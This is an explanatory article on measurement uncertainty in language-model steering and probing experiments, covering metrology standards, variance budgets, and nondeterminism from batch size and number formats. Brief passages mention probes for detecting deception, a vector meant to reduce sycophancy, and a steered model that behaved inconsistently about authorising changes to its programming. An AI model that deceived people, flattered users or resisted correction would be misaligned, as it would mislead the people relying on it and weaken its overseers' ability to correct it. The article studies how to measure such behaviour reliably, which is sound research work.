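# Uncertainty budgets for interpretability and steering experiments on language models

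## What steering and probing experiments measure, and how uncertainty is expressed

In a steering experiment, researchers change the numbers a language model computes while it runs and record how its behaviour shifts. In a probing experiment, they leave the computation unchanged and try to read information from it, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where a steering vector that makes a model more honest, or a probe that detects deception, would be valuable if it worked reliably. Most papers report the outcome as one number from one setup. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard methods for estimating how much that number would change under another, equally sensible setup.

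### Inside the model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, typically thousands of them, called activations. In the usual design, each layer computes an update from the current list and adds it to that list. Researchers call the resulting running total the residual stream. It is a natural place for experimenters to add their own changes because the layers also update it by addition.

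At the top of the stack the model computes a score z_i for each token i in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness from generation, but the text can still differ between runs. Floating-point rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and this can change the text that follows because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one.

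### Steering vectors and probes

Contrastive activation addition is a common and simple way to build a steering vector. The experimenter writes N pairs of texts. Both members of a pair contain the same question, but one ends with an answer that shows the target behaviour (x⁺) and the other with an answer that shows its opposite (x⁻). The experimenter runs each text through the model, records the activation a at a chosen layer ℓ and token position, and averages the differences:

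v = (1/N) Σ_i [a_ℓ(x_i⁺) − a_ℓ(x_i⁻)]

While the model generates new text, the experimenter adds a scaled copy of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ the altered one and α the steering strength. Taking differences within pairs cancels much of what the two texts share, such as the topic, but any other difference that is consistent across pairs stays in the vector v. If the x⁺ answers are also longer or more polite, v will partly represent length or politeness.

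A linear probe predicts a property of a text from the model's activations, without changing them. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the label, where h is the activation vector and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually report accuracy on texts they didn't use for fitting. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Steering comes closer to a causal test, but a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so careful experimenters also try a control, such as a random vector of the same length.

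### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team wants a model to express uncertainty more often. The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure is ordinary. The team could have chosen differently at every step.

| Step | What the team does | What could have changed the number |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Writes 200 questions, each with a doubtful and a confident answer | Other questions, other wording, a different 200 |
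| Reading activations | Records layer 14 at the last token of the answer | Another layer or token position |
| Fitting the direction | Averages the 200 differences | Another fitting method, or rescaling the vector |
| Setting the strength | Uses α = 2 at every generated token | Another α, or adding the vector at fewer tokens |
| Test items | Asks 100 new questions in one prompt template | Other questions, another template |
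| Generation | Samples one answer per question at temperature 0.7 | Another random seed, temperature, batch size or machine |
| Scoring | Has an LLM judge mark each answer as doubtful or not | Another judge, other instructions, human raters |
| Comparison | Finds doubt in 58 steered answers and 40 baseline answers | A baseline from an older run or a different template |

The team reports an effect of 18 percentage points. The pairs, layer and strength define the intervention. The questions, template, sampling settings and judge are more like parts of a measuring instrument, and changing them might change the measured effect of the same intervention. A probing experiment has similar components, but uses a classifier and a decision threshold instead of generation and judging.

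### The language of measurement

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which brings together eight international organisations, maintains two reference documents. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) defines the terms. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), gives the rules for calculating and stating uncertainty.

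The GUM and the VIM are both under revision. On its *GUM* page, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) still lists the 2008 text, a lightly corrected version of the 1995 original, with a 2026 amendment on nonlinear models. ISO/IEC's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), a new volume of worked examples, appeared in July 2026. The third edition of the VIM dates from 2008, with minor corrections in 2012. A draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for a vote from 21 April to 14 July 2026. Its central definition, that of uncertainty, nearly changed. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one proposal would have defined uncertainty as the doubt that remains after a measurement, with no mathematics. About 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds were in favour,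 but half wanted more justification, and the VIM working group kept the existing wording for the draft.

An uncertainty budget starts with the measurand, which JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". The change matters because what an experimenter measures may differ from what they intended to measure. The team in the example wanted to measure doubt, but a judge that reacts to words like "perhaps" measures hedging words.

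How much detail a definition needs depends on the accuracy required. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. We can state its length to the nearest millimetre without mentioning temperature, but to state it to the nearest micrometre we have to specify the temperature and air pressure, because the bar expands and contracts. The prompt template is a similar condition in a steering experiment. If the team defines its measurand as the effect under one exact template, variation between templates adds nothing to the uncertainty. If the team claims that the vector makes the model admit doubt, without naming a template, the uncertainty should include the spread across reasonable templates, or the result will look more precise than it is. When a quantity depends on a parameter, JCGM treats the whole dependence as the measurand, which for steering would mean a curve of effect against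 α.

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* excludes nominal properties, which are labels with no order or size, but includes counting. When a judge sorts text into categories, a single verdict of "doubtful" is therefore a label, while the share of doubtful answers among 100 is a quantity that the standard methods can handle. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that neither the VIM nor the GUM covers the uncertainty of an individual classifier output, and propose a treatment based on the probabilities of the possible labels. This gap matters more for probes, where a user may care about the verdict on a single text. The draft fourth edition of the VIM adds a chapter on nominal properties.

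Error is the difference between a result and the value of the measurand. Nobody can know it exactly, since that would require already knowing the value. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.26 measurement uncertainty* defines uncertainty as a non-negative number that describes the spread of values attributed to the measurand, based on the information used. A result with a large uncertainty can by luck have almost no error, and a result with a small stated uncertainty can have a large error if the experimenter missed a systematic effect. The stated uncertainty also doesn't cover blunders, such as accidentally running the baseline with a different template from the steered model.

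Metrologists divide accuracy into trueness, which is low when results are off in a consistent direction, and precision, which is low when they scatter. An example from software engineering shows how much results can depend on the instrument. In *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*, Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021) scored the work of 37 professional programmers with two suites of automated tests. Both suites exercised nearly all the code of a correct solution, and their scores correlated, but scores for the same piece of code differed by up to 60 per cent in either direction. At one of the two companies, switching suites turned a 24-point disadvantage for one programming task into a 21-point advantage. The experiments were designed to study the effect of writing tests before code. That effect had the same sign under both suites, but it was less than half as large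 under one as under the other, and neither suite could distinguish it from zero. A steering study that uses a single test set and a single judge cannot detect a problem like this.

A statement of precision should specify what stayed the same between measurements. Under repeatability conditions, the procedure, people, equipment and place stay fixed, and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, at least some of these change, and the experimenter should list which ones. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, applied the VIM's definitions to machine learning, using a program that grades essays by language learners. The original paper reported a score of 0.726. Belz collected seven more scores from four later studies, and the eight scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.732. Their standard deviation, corrected for the small sample, was 3.8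 per cent of their mean. One of the later researchers ran the original code with the original random seed and test data in two software environments and got 0.680 and 0.722, a gap that many papers in the field would present as an improvement.

Belz recommends first measuring repeatability, the baseline scatter, and then subtracting it from the scatter under changed conditions. Independent sources of variation add as variances, so it is better to subtract the squares of these two amounts. A gauge study, the industrial version of this idea, estimates several sources of variation in one designed experiment.

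### From separate uncertainties to one

JCGM classifies uncertainty by how it was evaluated. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. For the mean of n independent observations with standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty is s/√n. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification or informed judgement. If a value is known only to lie within ±a of the best estimate, with all values in that range equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. The two types do not correspond to random and systematic errors. Type B is not automatically the weaker evidence, because Type A estimates can be imprecise too. With ten normally distributed observations, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 24 per cent.

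Three statistical terms also come up often. A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have across many repetitions of the whole sampling process. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of those repetitions, often 95 per cent. The bootstrap approximates both by resampling the observed data with replacement many times and recalculating the estimate each time.

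To combine several uncertainties, the experimenter first writes the result as a function of its inputs, y = f(x₁, …, x_N). Each input has a standard uncertainty u_i and a sensitivity coefficient c_i = ∂f/∂x_i, which gives the change in the result per unit change in that input. Where the function is unknown, one can find c_i by experiment, changing one input and holding the others still. The combined standard uncertainty u_c then follows from

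u_c² = Σ_i c_i² u_i² + 2 Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j u_i u_j r_ij

where r_ij is the correlation between inputs i and j. The second sum holds the covariance terms, and it vanishes when the inputs are independent.

In the invented experiment, the effect is the steered score minus the baseline score, so the coefficients are +1 and −1. With 100 questions, each score has a standard uncertainty of about 5 points. If the two scores were independent, the effect would have an uncertainty of 7.0 points. But both runs used the same questions, and the model tends to express doubt on the same ones in each run. If steering turned 24 answers from confident to doubtful and 6 from doubtful to confident, the correlation is 0.45, the covariance term is negative, and the uncertainty falls to 5.2 points.

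Suppose an earlier comparison with human raters suggests that the judge distorts the effect by at most 3 points either way. That is a Type B component of 3/√3, or 1.7 points. It raises the total only to 5.5 because the rule adds squares, so the largest term dominates. The team should not add another term for sampling at temperature 0.7. It drew one fresh answer per question, so the scatter across questions already includes that randomness, and JCGM warns against counting a component twice. The 5.5 points do not include uncertainty from the choice of layer, training pairs or template, because the team never varied them.

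Correlation can also increase the combined uncertainty. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. Treating the resistors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the series. The correct value is 1 ohm because any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction. Similarly, averaging a steering effect over ten templates does not reduce the judge's bias if the same judge scores them all.

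The rule treats the function as a straight line near the measured point. This approximation is often good enough, but it can be inaccurate for steering, because doubling α may not double the effect and no score can exceed 100 per cent. The 2026 amendment covers such cases. Its committee draft, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds that when the function is strongly curved, both the estimate and its uncertainty need correcting. A 2008 supplement on BIPM's list offers a Monte Carlo method instead, which draws the inputs at random from their distributions many times and examines the spread of the results.

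For readers who want a range, the last step is the expanded uncertainty,

U = k·u_c

where the coverage factor k is usually between 2 and 3. With k = 2 the team would report an effect of 18 ± 11 percentage points. JCGM avoids calling this a confidence interval, a term that strictly applies only when every component comes from a Type A evaluation, and the judge's component here does not. It also asks authors always to state k, so that anyone who wants to use the result in a further calculation can divide by it and recover u_c.

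## Three views of how to make these results trustworthy

The team that reported an effect of 18 ± 11 percentage points had tried one template, one judge, one machine and one vector. Researchers who worry about such results disagree about what the team should do next. Some would measure more sources of variation and widen the interval. Others would first remove the variation that comes from the computer. A third group would ask whether something other than doubt produced the 18 points. Only the third group works mainly on steering. The other arguments come from benchmark testing and related parts of interpretability, but they also apply to steering experiments because these use the same software, prompts and judges.

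### Measure every source of variation

The usual confidence interval shrinks as the number of test items grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that adding items does not reduce the variation from prompt wording and the choice of judge. An interval that omits these sources therefore becomes less reliable as more items are added.

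Suppose the true effect in the doubt experiment differs between reasonable templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. For N questions spread evenly over V templates, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

u² = σ_q²/N + σ_t²/V

where σ_q is the scatter between single questions, here 52 points, and σ_t is the scatter between templates. With 100 questions in one template, an interval based on the questions alone is ±10.4 points, and it would contain the average effect across templates about 89 per cent of the time. With 10,000 questions in the same template, the interval shrinks to ±1.0 and contains that average only about 20 per cent of the time.

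Unmeasured variation is also easy to exploit, even by accident. A team that tries ten templates and reports the best one gains about 1.5 standard deviations on average, or 6 points in this example. Messing proposes running a small pilot that varies several factors at once, then calculating which change to the design would reduce the uncertainty most. About 180 model calls can be enough to identify the largest source of uncertainty.

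Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make a similar case for circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is estimated from a sample of inputs, and in their tests it often changed when they resampled the inputs. They want researchers to report this instability routinely, using the bootstrap, and to report separately how much the circuit depends on choices of method. A steering vector is also estimated from a sample, by averaging, so another 200 training pairs would give a somewhat different vector.

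The main limit of this approach, Messing concedes, is that the projections "target precision, not accuracy". Averaging over the judges does not remove any bias they all share.

### Remove the noise at its source

In the September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He rejects as "defeatism" the attitude, common among engineers, that small numerical discrepancies are tolerable because a language model's outputs are probabilistic anyway. He traced most of the variation that users see at temperature zero to a lack of batch invariance. Across 1,000 completions of one prompt, batch-invariant code reduced the number of different texts from 80 to one.

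This is appealing for steering because the team can run the steered setup with α = 0 and check that the output matches the baseline bit for bit. If it matches, any change that appears when the team turns the vector on comes from the vector, which an error bar can't establish for a single answer. If it doesn't, something besides the vector differs between the two runs, and the team can look for it before measuring anything.

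Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add that numerical noise is a problem even when researchers report a standard deviation, because that figure combines the model's own uncertainty with rounding effects that depend on the hardware. Readers may attribute all of it to the model. Results that nobody can reproduce exactly also make it harder to tell an improved method from random variation.

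However, a run that repeats exactly still covers only one of the many setups the team could have chosen. The vector caused the difference in that setup, but another template might give half the effect or none. He also notes that the numbers can change with a different GPU or software version.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making bitwise determinism the goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and one fixed answer hides how spread out that distribution is. They accept that bitwise determinism helps with debugging and audits, but they give priority to distributional reproducibility, where the frequencies of different answers stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches, and to semantic stability, where the meaning stays the same even if the words change. An effect defined as a change in the share of doubtful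 answers depends mostly on the answer frequencies.

A steering experiment in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates their point. The experiment steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about taking a car now or a better one in a year. At the deciding token, steering raised "immediate" from outside the ten most likely tokens to a probability of 0.39, equal to that of "latter". The completion still favoured waiting, so a perfectly repeatable greedy run could show the same apparent failure every time.

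Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can also increase their variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a test where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With enough sampled answers per question, the variance between question scores falls to 1/12. At temperature zero, every question scores either 0 or 1, and the variance is 1/4 however often the researcher repeats the run. This is an argument against greedy decoding but not against batch invariance, because a team with batch-invariant code and a saved random seed can sample at temperature 0.7 and still reproduce every answer.

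### Look for errors that every run shares

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) starts from the point that a change in behaviour does not identify its cause. It studies a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Such a vector might make the model rely more on the facts, or it might just make it contradict people. Luo and colleagues tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases the vector raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the number a paper would normally report. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. A team that tested only mistaken users could make its estimate more precise by adding seeds, templates and judges, but it would still not know whether the vector had made the model more accurate or just more likely to disagree.

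The usual control, a random vector of the same length, shows less than many researchers assume. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Beating such vectors shows that the steering vector works better than an arbitrary direction, but not that it represents the intended concept. Vectors of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scale each vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They also split "steering worked" into claims that need separate tests, such as that the score moved, that it moved more than under the controls, that reversing the vector reverses the effect, and that the effect carries over to new data.

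Pres and colleagues had argued along these lines two years earlier, asking for tests on open-ended text, attention to the model's probabilities, measures that allow comparison across behaviours, and an informative baseline. One of their vectors was meant to make the model accept correction. The steered model authorised a change to its programming when it was given two options to choose from. When the options were removed, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation, a discrepancy that repeating the multiple-choice test would not have revealed.

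Probes have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard software found meaningful activity in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. A probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. A larger test set would narrow the interval around that accuracy, but the result still wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned anything about sentiment. Comparing a trained network with a randomised one addresses the problem directly.

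A comparison with random vectors needs enough of them to reach the chosen significance threshold. If a team compares its vector with B random ones, the smallest p-value it can obtain is 1/(B + 1). Luo and colleagues used three kinds of control and corrected for making three comparisons, so with 100 vectors of each kind, as in their first attempt, they could not obtain a corrected p-value below about 0.03. They needed at least 299 of each kind to reach their threshold of 0.01, and used 320. They also warn that failing the test is not evidence of no effect, because part of the test may have too little power to detect one.

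### A case that involves all three

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared six inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate text from it. They used the same model weights, prompts and GPU throughout, with greedy decoding, processed one prompt at a time, and ran every test with twelve seeds. On three of the four benchmarks, most combinations of model and engine gave identical scores across all twelve seeds.

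The engines still gave different scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5 per cent in the reference engine and 61.9 per cent in Ollama, a popular alternative. Both scores had a standard deviation of zero. Much of the gap came from two Ollama defaults, which added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repetition. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and in a separate test switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Smaller numerical differences remained after such corrections, with no consistent direction.

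Exact repetition did not reveal the gap between engines, and an uncertainty estimate based on repeated runs would have missed it too. As Pape and colleagues put it, repetition "cannot eliminate systematic differences between engines". An uncertainty budget would have revealed the gap only if someone had thought to vary the engine. Even then, it would have been wrong to add 16.6 points of spread to the uncertainty, because anyone can correct the setting. Metrologists correct a known systematic effect and keep only the uncertainty of the correction. Repeatability did make the diagnosis easier, because when a score has no scatter, a researcher can change one setting and see exactly how it affects the score.

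If a steering team runs the baseline and the steered model in the same engine, some of this error cancels when it subtracts one score from the other. If it takes the baseline from Ollama but runs the steered model in the reference engine, the measured effect includes the whole gap between the engines. A gap of 16.6 points could account for nearly all of an 18-point effect, even if the steering vector did nothing.

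### What remains in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about which sources of uncertainty are largest, and that seems to depend on the task. Messing found that disagreement between judges mattered most in one safety test, and differences between questions mattered most in a multiple-choice test. Yuan and colleagues found large rounding effects on a set of only 30 mathematics problems. Researchers therefore can't assume that a ranking from someone else's experiment holds for theirs.

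Researchers can more easily tell in advance whether an error will average out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides total noise into prediction noise, from sampling an answer to a question, and data noise, from using a limited set of questions. Reducing each takes a different kind of repetition, and some errors cannot be reduced by repetition at all.

| Source of error | Does averaging reduce it? | What else helps |
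|---|---|---|
| Rounding and batch size | Yes, if these effects vary between runs | Batch-invariant code or higher precision |
| Sampled answers | Yes, with more answers per question | Using token probabilities directly |
| Choice of questions | Yes, with more questions | Comparing both arms on the same questions |
| Choice of template | Yes, with more templates | Limiting the claim to one template |
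| Bias shared by all judges | No | Checking against human raters |
| Different settings in the two arms | No | Checking that α = 0 reproduces the baseline |
| A vector that represents something else | No | Controls and reversed test cases |

A deeper disagreement is over the measurand, the quantity being measured. One deterministic run is enough to measure an effect defined under one exact setup, but not an effect claimed to hold across templates. The question of which direction is "the model's doubt direction" may have no unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a question non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and notes that better uncertainty estimates do not by themselves solve this. But Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results don't prove that a question is non-identifiable, since too little data can also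 cause them.

In practice the positions are mostly compatible. Yuan and colleagues, who want to remove numerical noise, still recommend many sampled runs with error bars for anyone who has the resources, and 32-bit precision for a single greedy run. The positions conflict when a team fixes every setting, gets a perfectly repeatable number and then bases a general claim on it.

When money and computing time are limited, it makes sense to start with the checks that need little of either, because an uncertainty budget for a faulty comparison is of little use. These include checking that α = 0 reproduces the baseline and running some controls, since twenty randomised comparisons are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Full determinism takes more computing time. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the standard software finished a job in 26 seconds, while the first deterministic version took 55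 and an improved one took 42. The pilot results should then guide what to do next. In the doubt experiment, the uncertainty is 6.6 points, counting questions and templates but not the judge. Another 100 questions in the same template would reduce it to 5.4, while the same 100 questions in a second template would reduce it to 4.6 with the same number of model calls.

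## Do batch size and numerical precision change the result?

Rounding errors very often change the wording of a model's answers. They usually change its test score by a point or so, and they rarely change a probe's result unless the probe runs on text the model generated. A team can remove most of this noise, but doing so takes more computing time.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

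Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, then 1234 again, which rounds to 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which rounds to 1240. The rounding is correct at every step in both cases, but the result depends on the order of addition.

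Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the digits, compared with 10 in float16 and 23 in float32. Yuan and colleagues give an example where the order of addition changes the result in bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In float32 the two orders agree.

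Each number that a matrix multiplication produces in a language model is a sum of thousands of products. The GPU programs that compute these sums, called kernels, divide the work in whatever way is fastest. With a large batch, there are enough sums for each GPU core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, send the parts to different cores and add the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same thing happens in normalisation, which rescales the activations, and in attention, where the model combines information from different tokens. In attention, the order can also depend on how the software splits a long prompt.

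Batch size can change a model's output even at temperature zero. It determines the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which affects the last digits of the scores for the next token, and those digits can settle a near tie. A user who sends the same request twice may therefore get different answers, because other traffic on the server determines the batch size. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers. Many engineers instead blame GPU cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the operations that generate text almost never depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

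Batch size varies even on a private GPU. A hundred questions in batches of 16 leave a final batch of four. Many inference engines also let new requests join as old ones finish, so the batch size changes while the model is writing. If steering makes the answers longer, the batch will shrink at different times than in the baseline run.

Thinking Machines Lab collected 1,000 answers from a large Qwen3 model to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, and counted 80 different texts. The most common text appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 named Queens as Feynman's birthplace and eight named New York City. Batch-invariant kernels removed this variation by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. Much of the resulting slowdown came from attention code that nobody had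 yet optimised. Fixing the order in matrix multiplication alone reduced speed by about 20 per cent.

A larger change in batch size doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt by itself and in four kinds of batch on Qwen3-8B. The answers from one batch of 32 and two of 128 matched the answer from the prompt run by itself, but the answer from a batch of 8 differed from token 58 onwards. So checking one other batch size isn't enough to show that a setup is stable.

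### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated this in each number format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

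| Model | bfloat16: AIME'24 | bfloat16: MATH500 | float16: AIME'24 | float16: MATH500 | float32: AIME'24 | float32: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

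The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, because each problem on that test is worth 3.3 points. The two DeepSeek models also reason at length before answering, and every extra token adds another chance of a near tie. On the larger test the same model's score varies by about one point, even though more than 90 per cent of its answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. Because the 12 configurations change the hardware as well as the batch size, these figures are a rough upper limit for a team that always uses the same machine.

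Two papers report direct counts of changed outcomes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports running four models twice with identical greedy settings on 6,596 reworded versions of school mathematics questions. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, and accuracy did not shift systematically. Answer length matters here too. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), no outcomes changed between runs on sorting banking queries by type, which needs only short answers, but up to 9.3 per cent changed on school mathematics. Even on the mathematics task, one prompt's scores stayed within 1.4 percentage points of each other over three repeats (62.3, 63.7 and 63.3 per cent).

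If changes go either way with equal probability, their effect on a score is easy to estimate. When a share f of N verdicts changes between two runs, the two scores differ with a standard deviation of

√(f/N)

For the doubt experiment, with 100 questions and 2 per cent of verdicts changing, this is 1.4 points. Each run contributes half of that variance. The effect is the difference between a steered run and an unsteered run, so numerical noise also gives it a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points. The team should not add this to the 5.2 points from the scatter between questions. Each answer was produced with its own rounding errors, so the scatter already includes this noise, just as it includes the randomness of sampling at temperature 0.7. Rounding accounts for about 7 per cent of the total variance.

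That reasoning fails when precision pushes every answer in the same direction. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports such a case for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 4.55 in float32 and 6.68 in bfloat16. The model's scores for the next token share a large offset, with a median of 1,061, while the top two scores typically differ by 0.73. Near 1,061, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, so the format erases most of the ranking. Storing the weights in bfloat16 but calculating in float32 gave a loss of 4.56, almost the same as using float32 throughout. Repeating the experiment would not average this error away. If a team loaded its baseline in one format and its steered model in the other, the whole shift would appear as an effect of steering.

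Changing the engine can also affect scores more than changing the batch size. Pape and colleagues found that, at a batch size of 4, repeated runs in the same engine had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, while one model's score differed by 4.55 points between engines.

Running everything in float32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34 per cent less memory than full float32, and with it fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

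### Do probes give the same verdicts?

A probe reads activations directly, so rounding might affect it more than it affects a score based on finished answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model processed film reviews and text messages at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in all three number formats, then generated 20 tokens by greedy decoding. Khatri saved activations at four depths in the network and four positions in the text: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

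Khatri trained linear probes and two kinds of small neural network to classify whether a review was positive or a message was spam. He trained each probe on activations from batch size 4 in one numerical format, then tested it on activations from the other configurations. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number that float16 can hold and became invalid values, so Khatri discarded every probe that depended on them, leaving 768.

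Under bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the prompt activations of the two 8-billion-parameter models by about 1 per cent of their length. Under float16, the change was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. The noise had no consistent direction. Activations at batch size 16 were about as far from those at 8 as from those at 4, but a steady drift would have put them farther from those at 4.

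At the prompt, this hardly affected the probes, whose accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. Khatri also ran the probes trained on float32 activations from the final layer on both runs in each pair and compared their predictions example by example. At the prompt, only 0.076 per cent of the predictions changed, or about one in 1,300.

During generation, however, changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first token for 2.1 per cent of the texts, and by the 20th token the two runs differed in a quarter of cases. The next table pools all pairs of configurations, including those that differ in number format, and separates texts whose saved tokens matched from those whose tokens had diverged.

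| Token the probe reads | All verdicts changed (%) | Changed where tokens matched (%) | Changed where tokens diverged (%) | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 | 0.31 |

The probe's classification almost never changes when the text stays the same. If the text has diverged, the probe is applied to a different continuation, and by the 20th token its classification changes in 12.9 per cent of cases. The correct label stays the same because it belongs to the original review or message.

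Most of these changes cancel out, so they don't affect accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, each changed verdict makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and accuracy changes only by the difference between the two counts. In the test set of 1,066 reviews, 2.76 per cent would be about 29 changed verdicts, while an accuracy change of 0.31 points is a net change of about three. Khatri found the changes evenly balanced between the two classes, and the probes' ability to rank positive examples above negative ones was almost unaffected. A researcher who reports only a probe's accuracy can therefore ignore most of these changes, but a company that uses the probe to block individual messages can't. Khatri recommends reporting agreement example by example.

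In float32, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations and no recorded tokens. This is weaker evidence than 201,960 separate texts would give, because Khatri used 1,870 texts and counted them again for each model, pair of batch sizes, type of probe and position. Still, the same texts produced thousands of changes in other settings. The two larger models needed a bigger GPU for float32, so their comparisons between formats also involve a change of hardware, but their comparisons between batch sizes don't.

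The same change of batch size in bfloat16 altered 2.1 per cent of the model's first tokens but only 0.14 per cent of probe verdicts at the prompt. A probe that separates two classes well has few examples near its boundary, while the top two of a model's hundred thousand possible tokens often have similar probabilities. This also limits how far the probe result generalises, because spam and film reviews are easy to classify, and a deception probe with a threshold set for very few false alarms may have many more examples near the boundary. Production servers also use much larger batches than 16.

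An earlier reproducibility study by Khatri and Dun Li Chan, *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (2026), tested safety probes across several model families. According to Khatri, it found that batch size had little effect on prompt activations. Khatri's later study found the same and also reports results for generated text. Researchers who need to probe generated text can avoid much of the problem by saving the text once and running it back through the model in a fixed configuration, so that the probe always runs on the same words.

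### Do refusals change with batch size?

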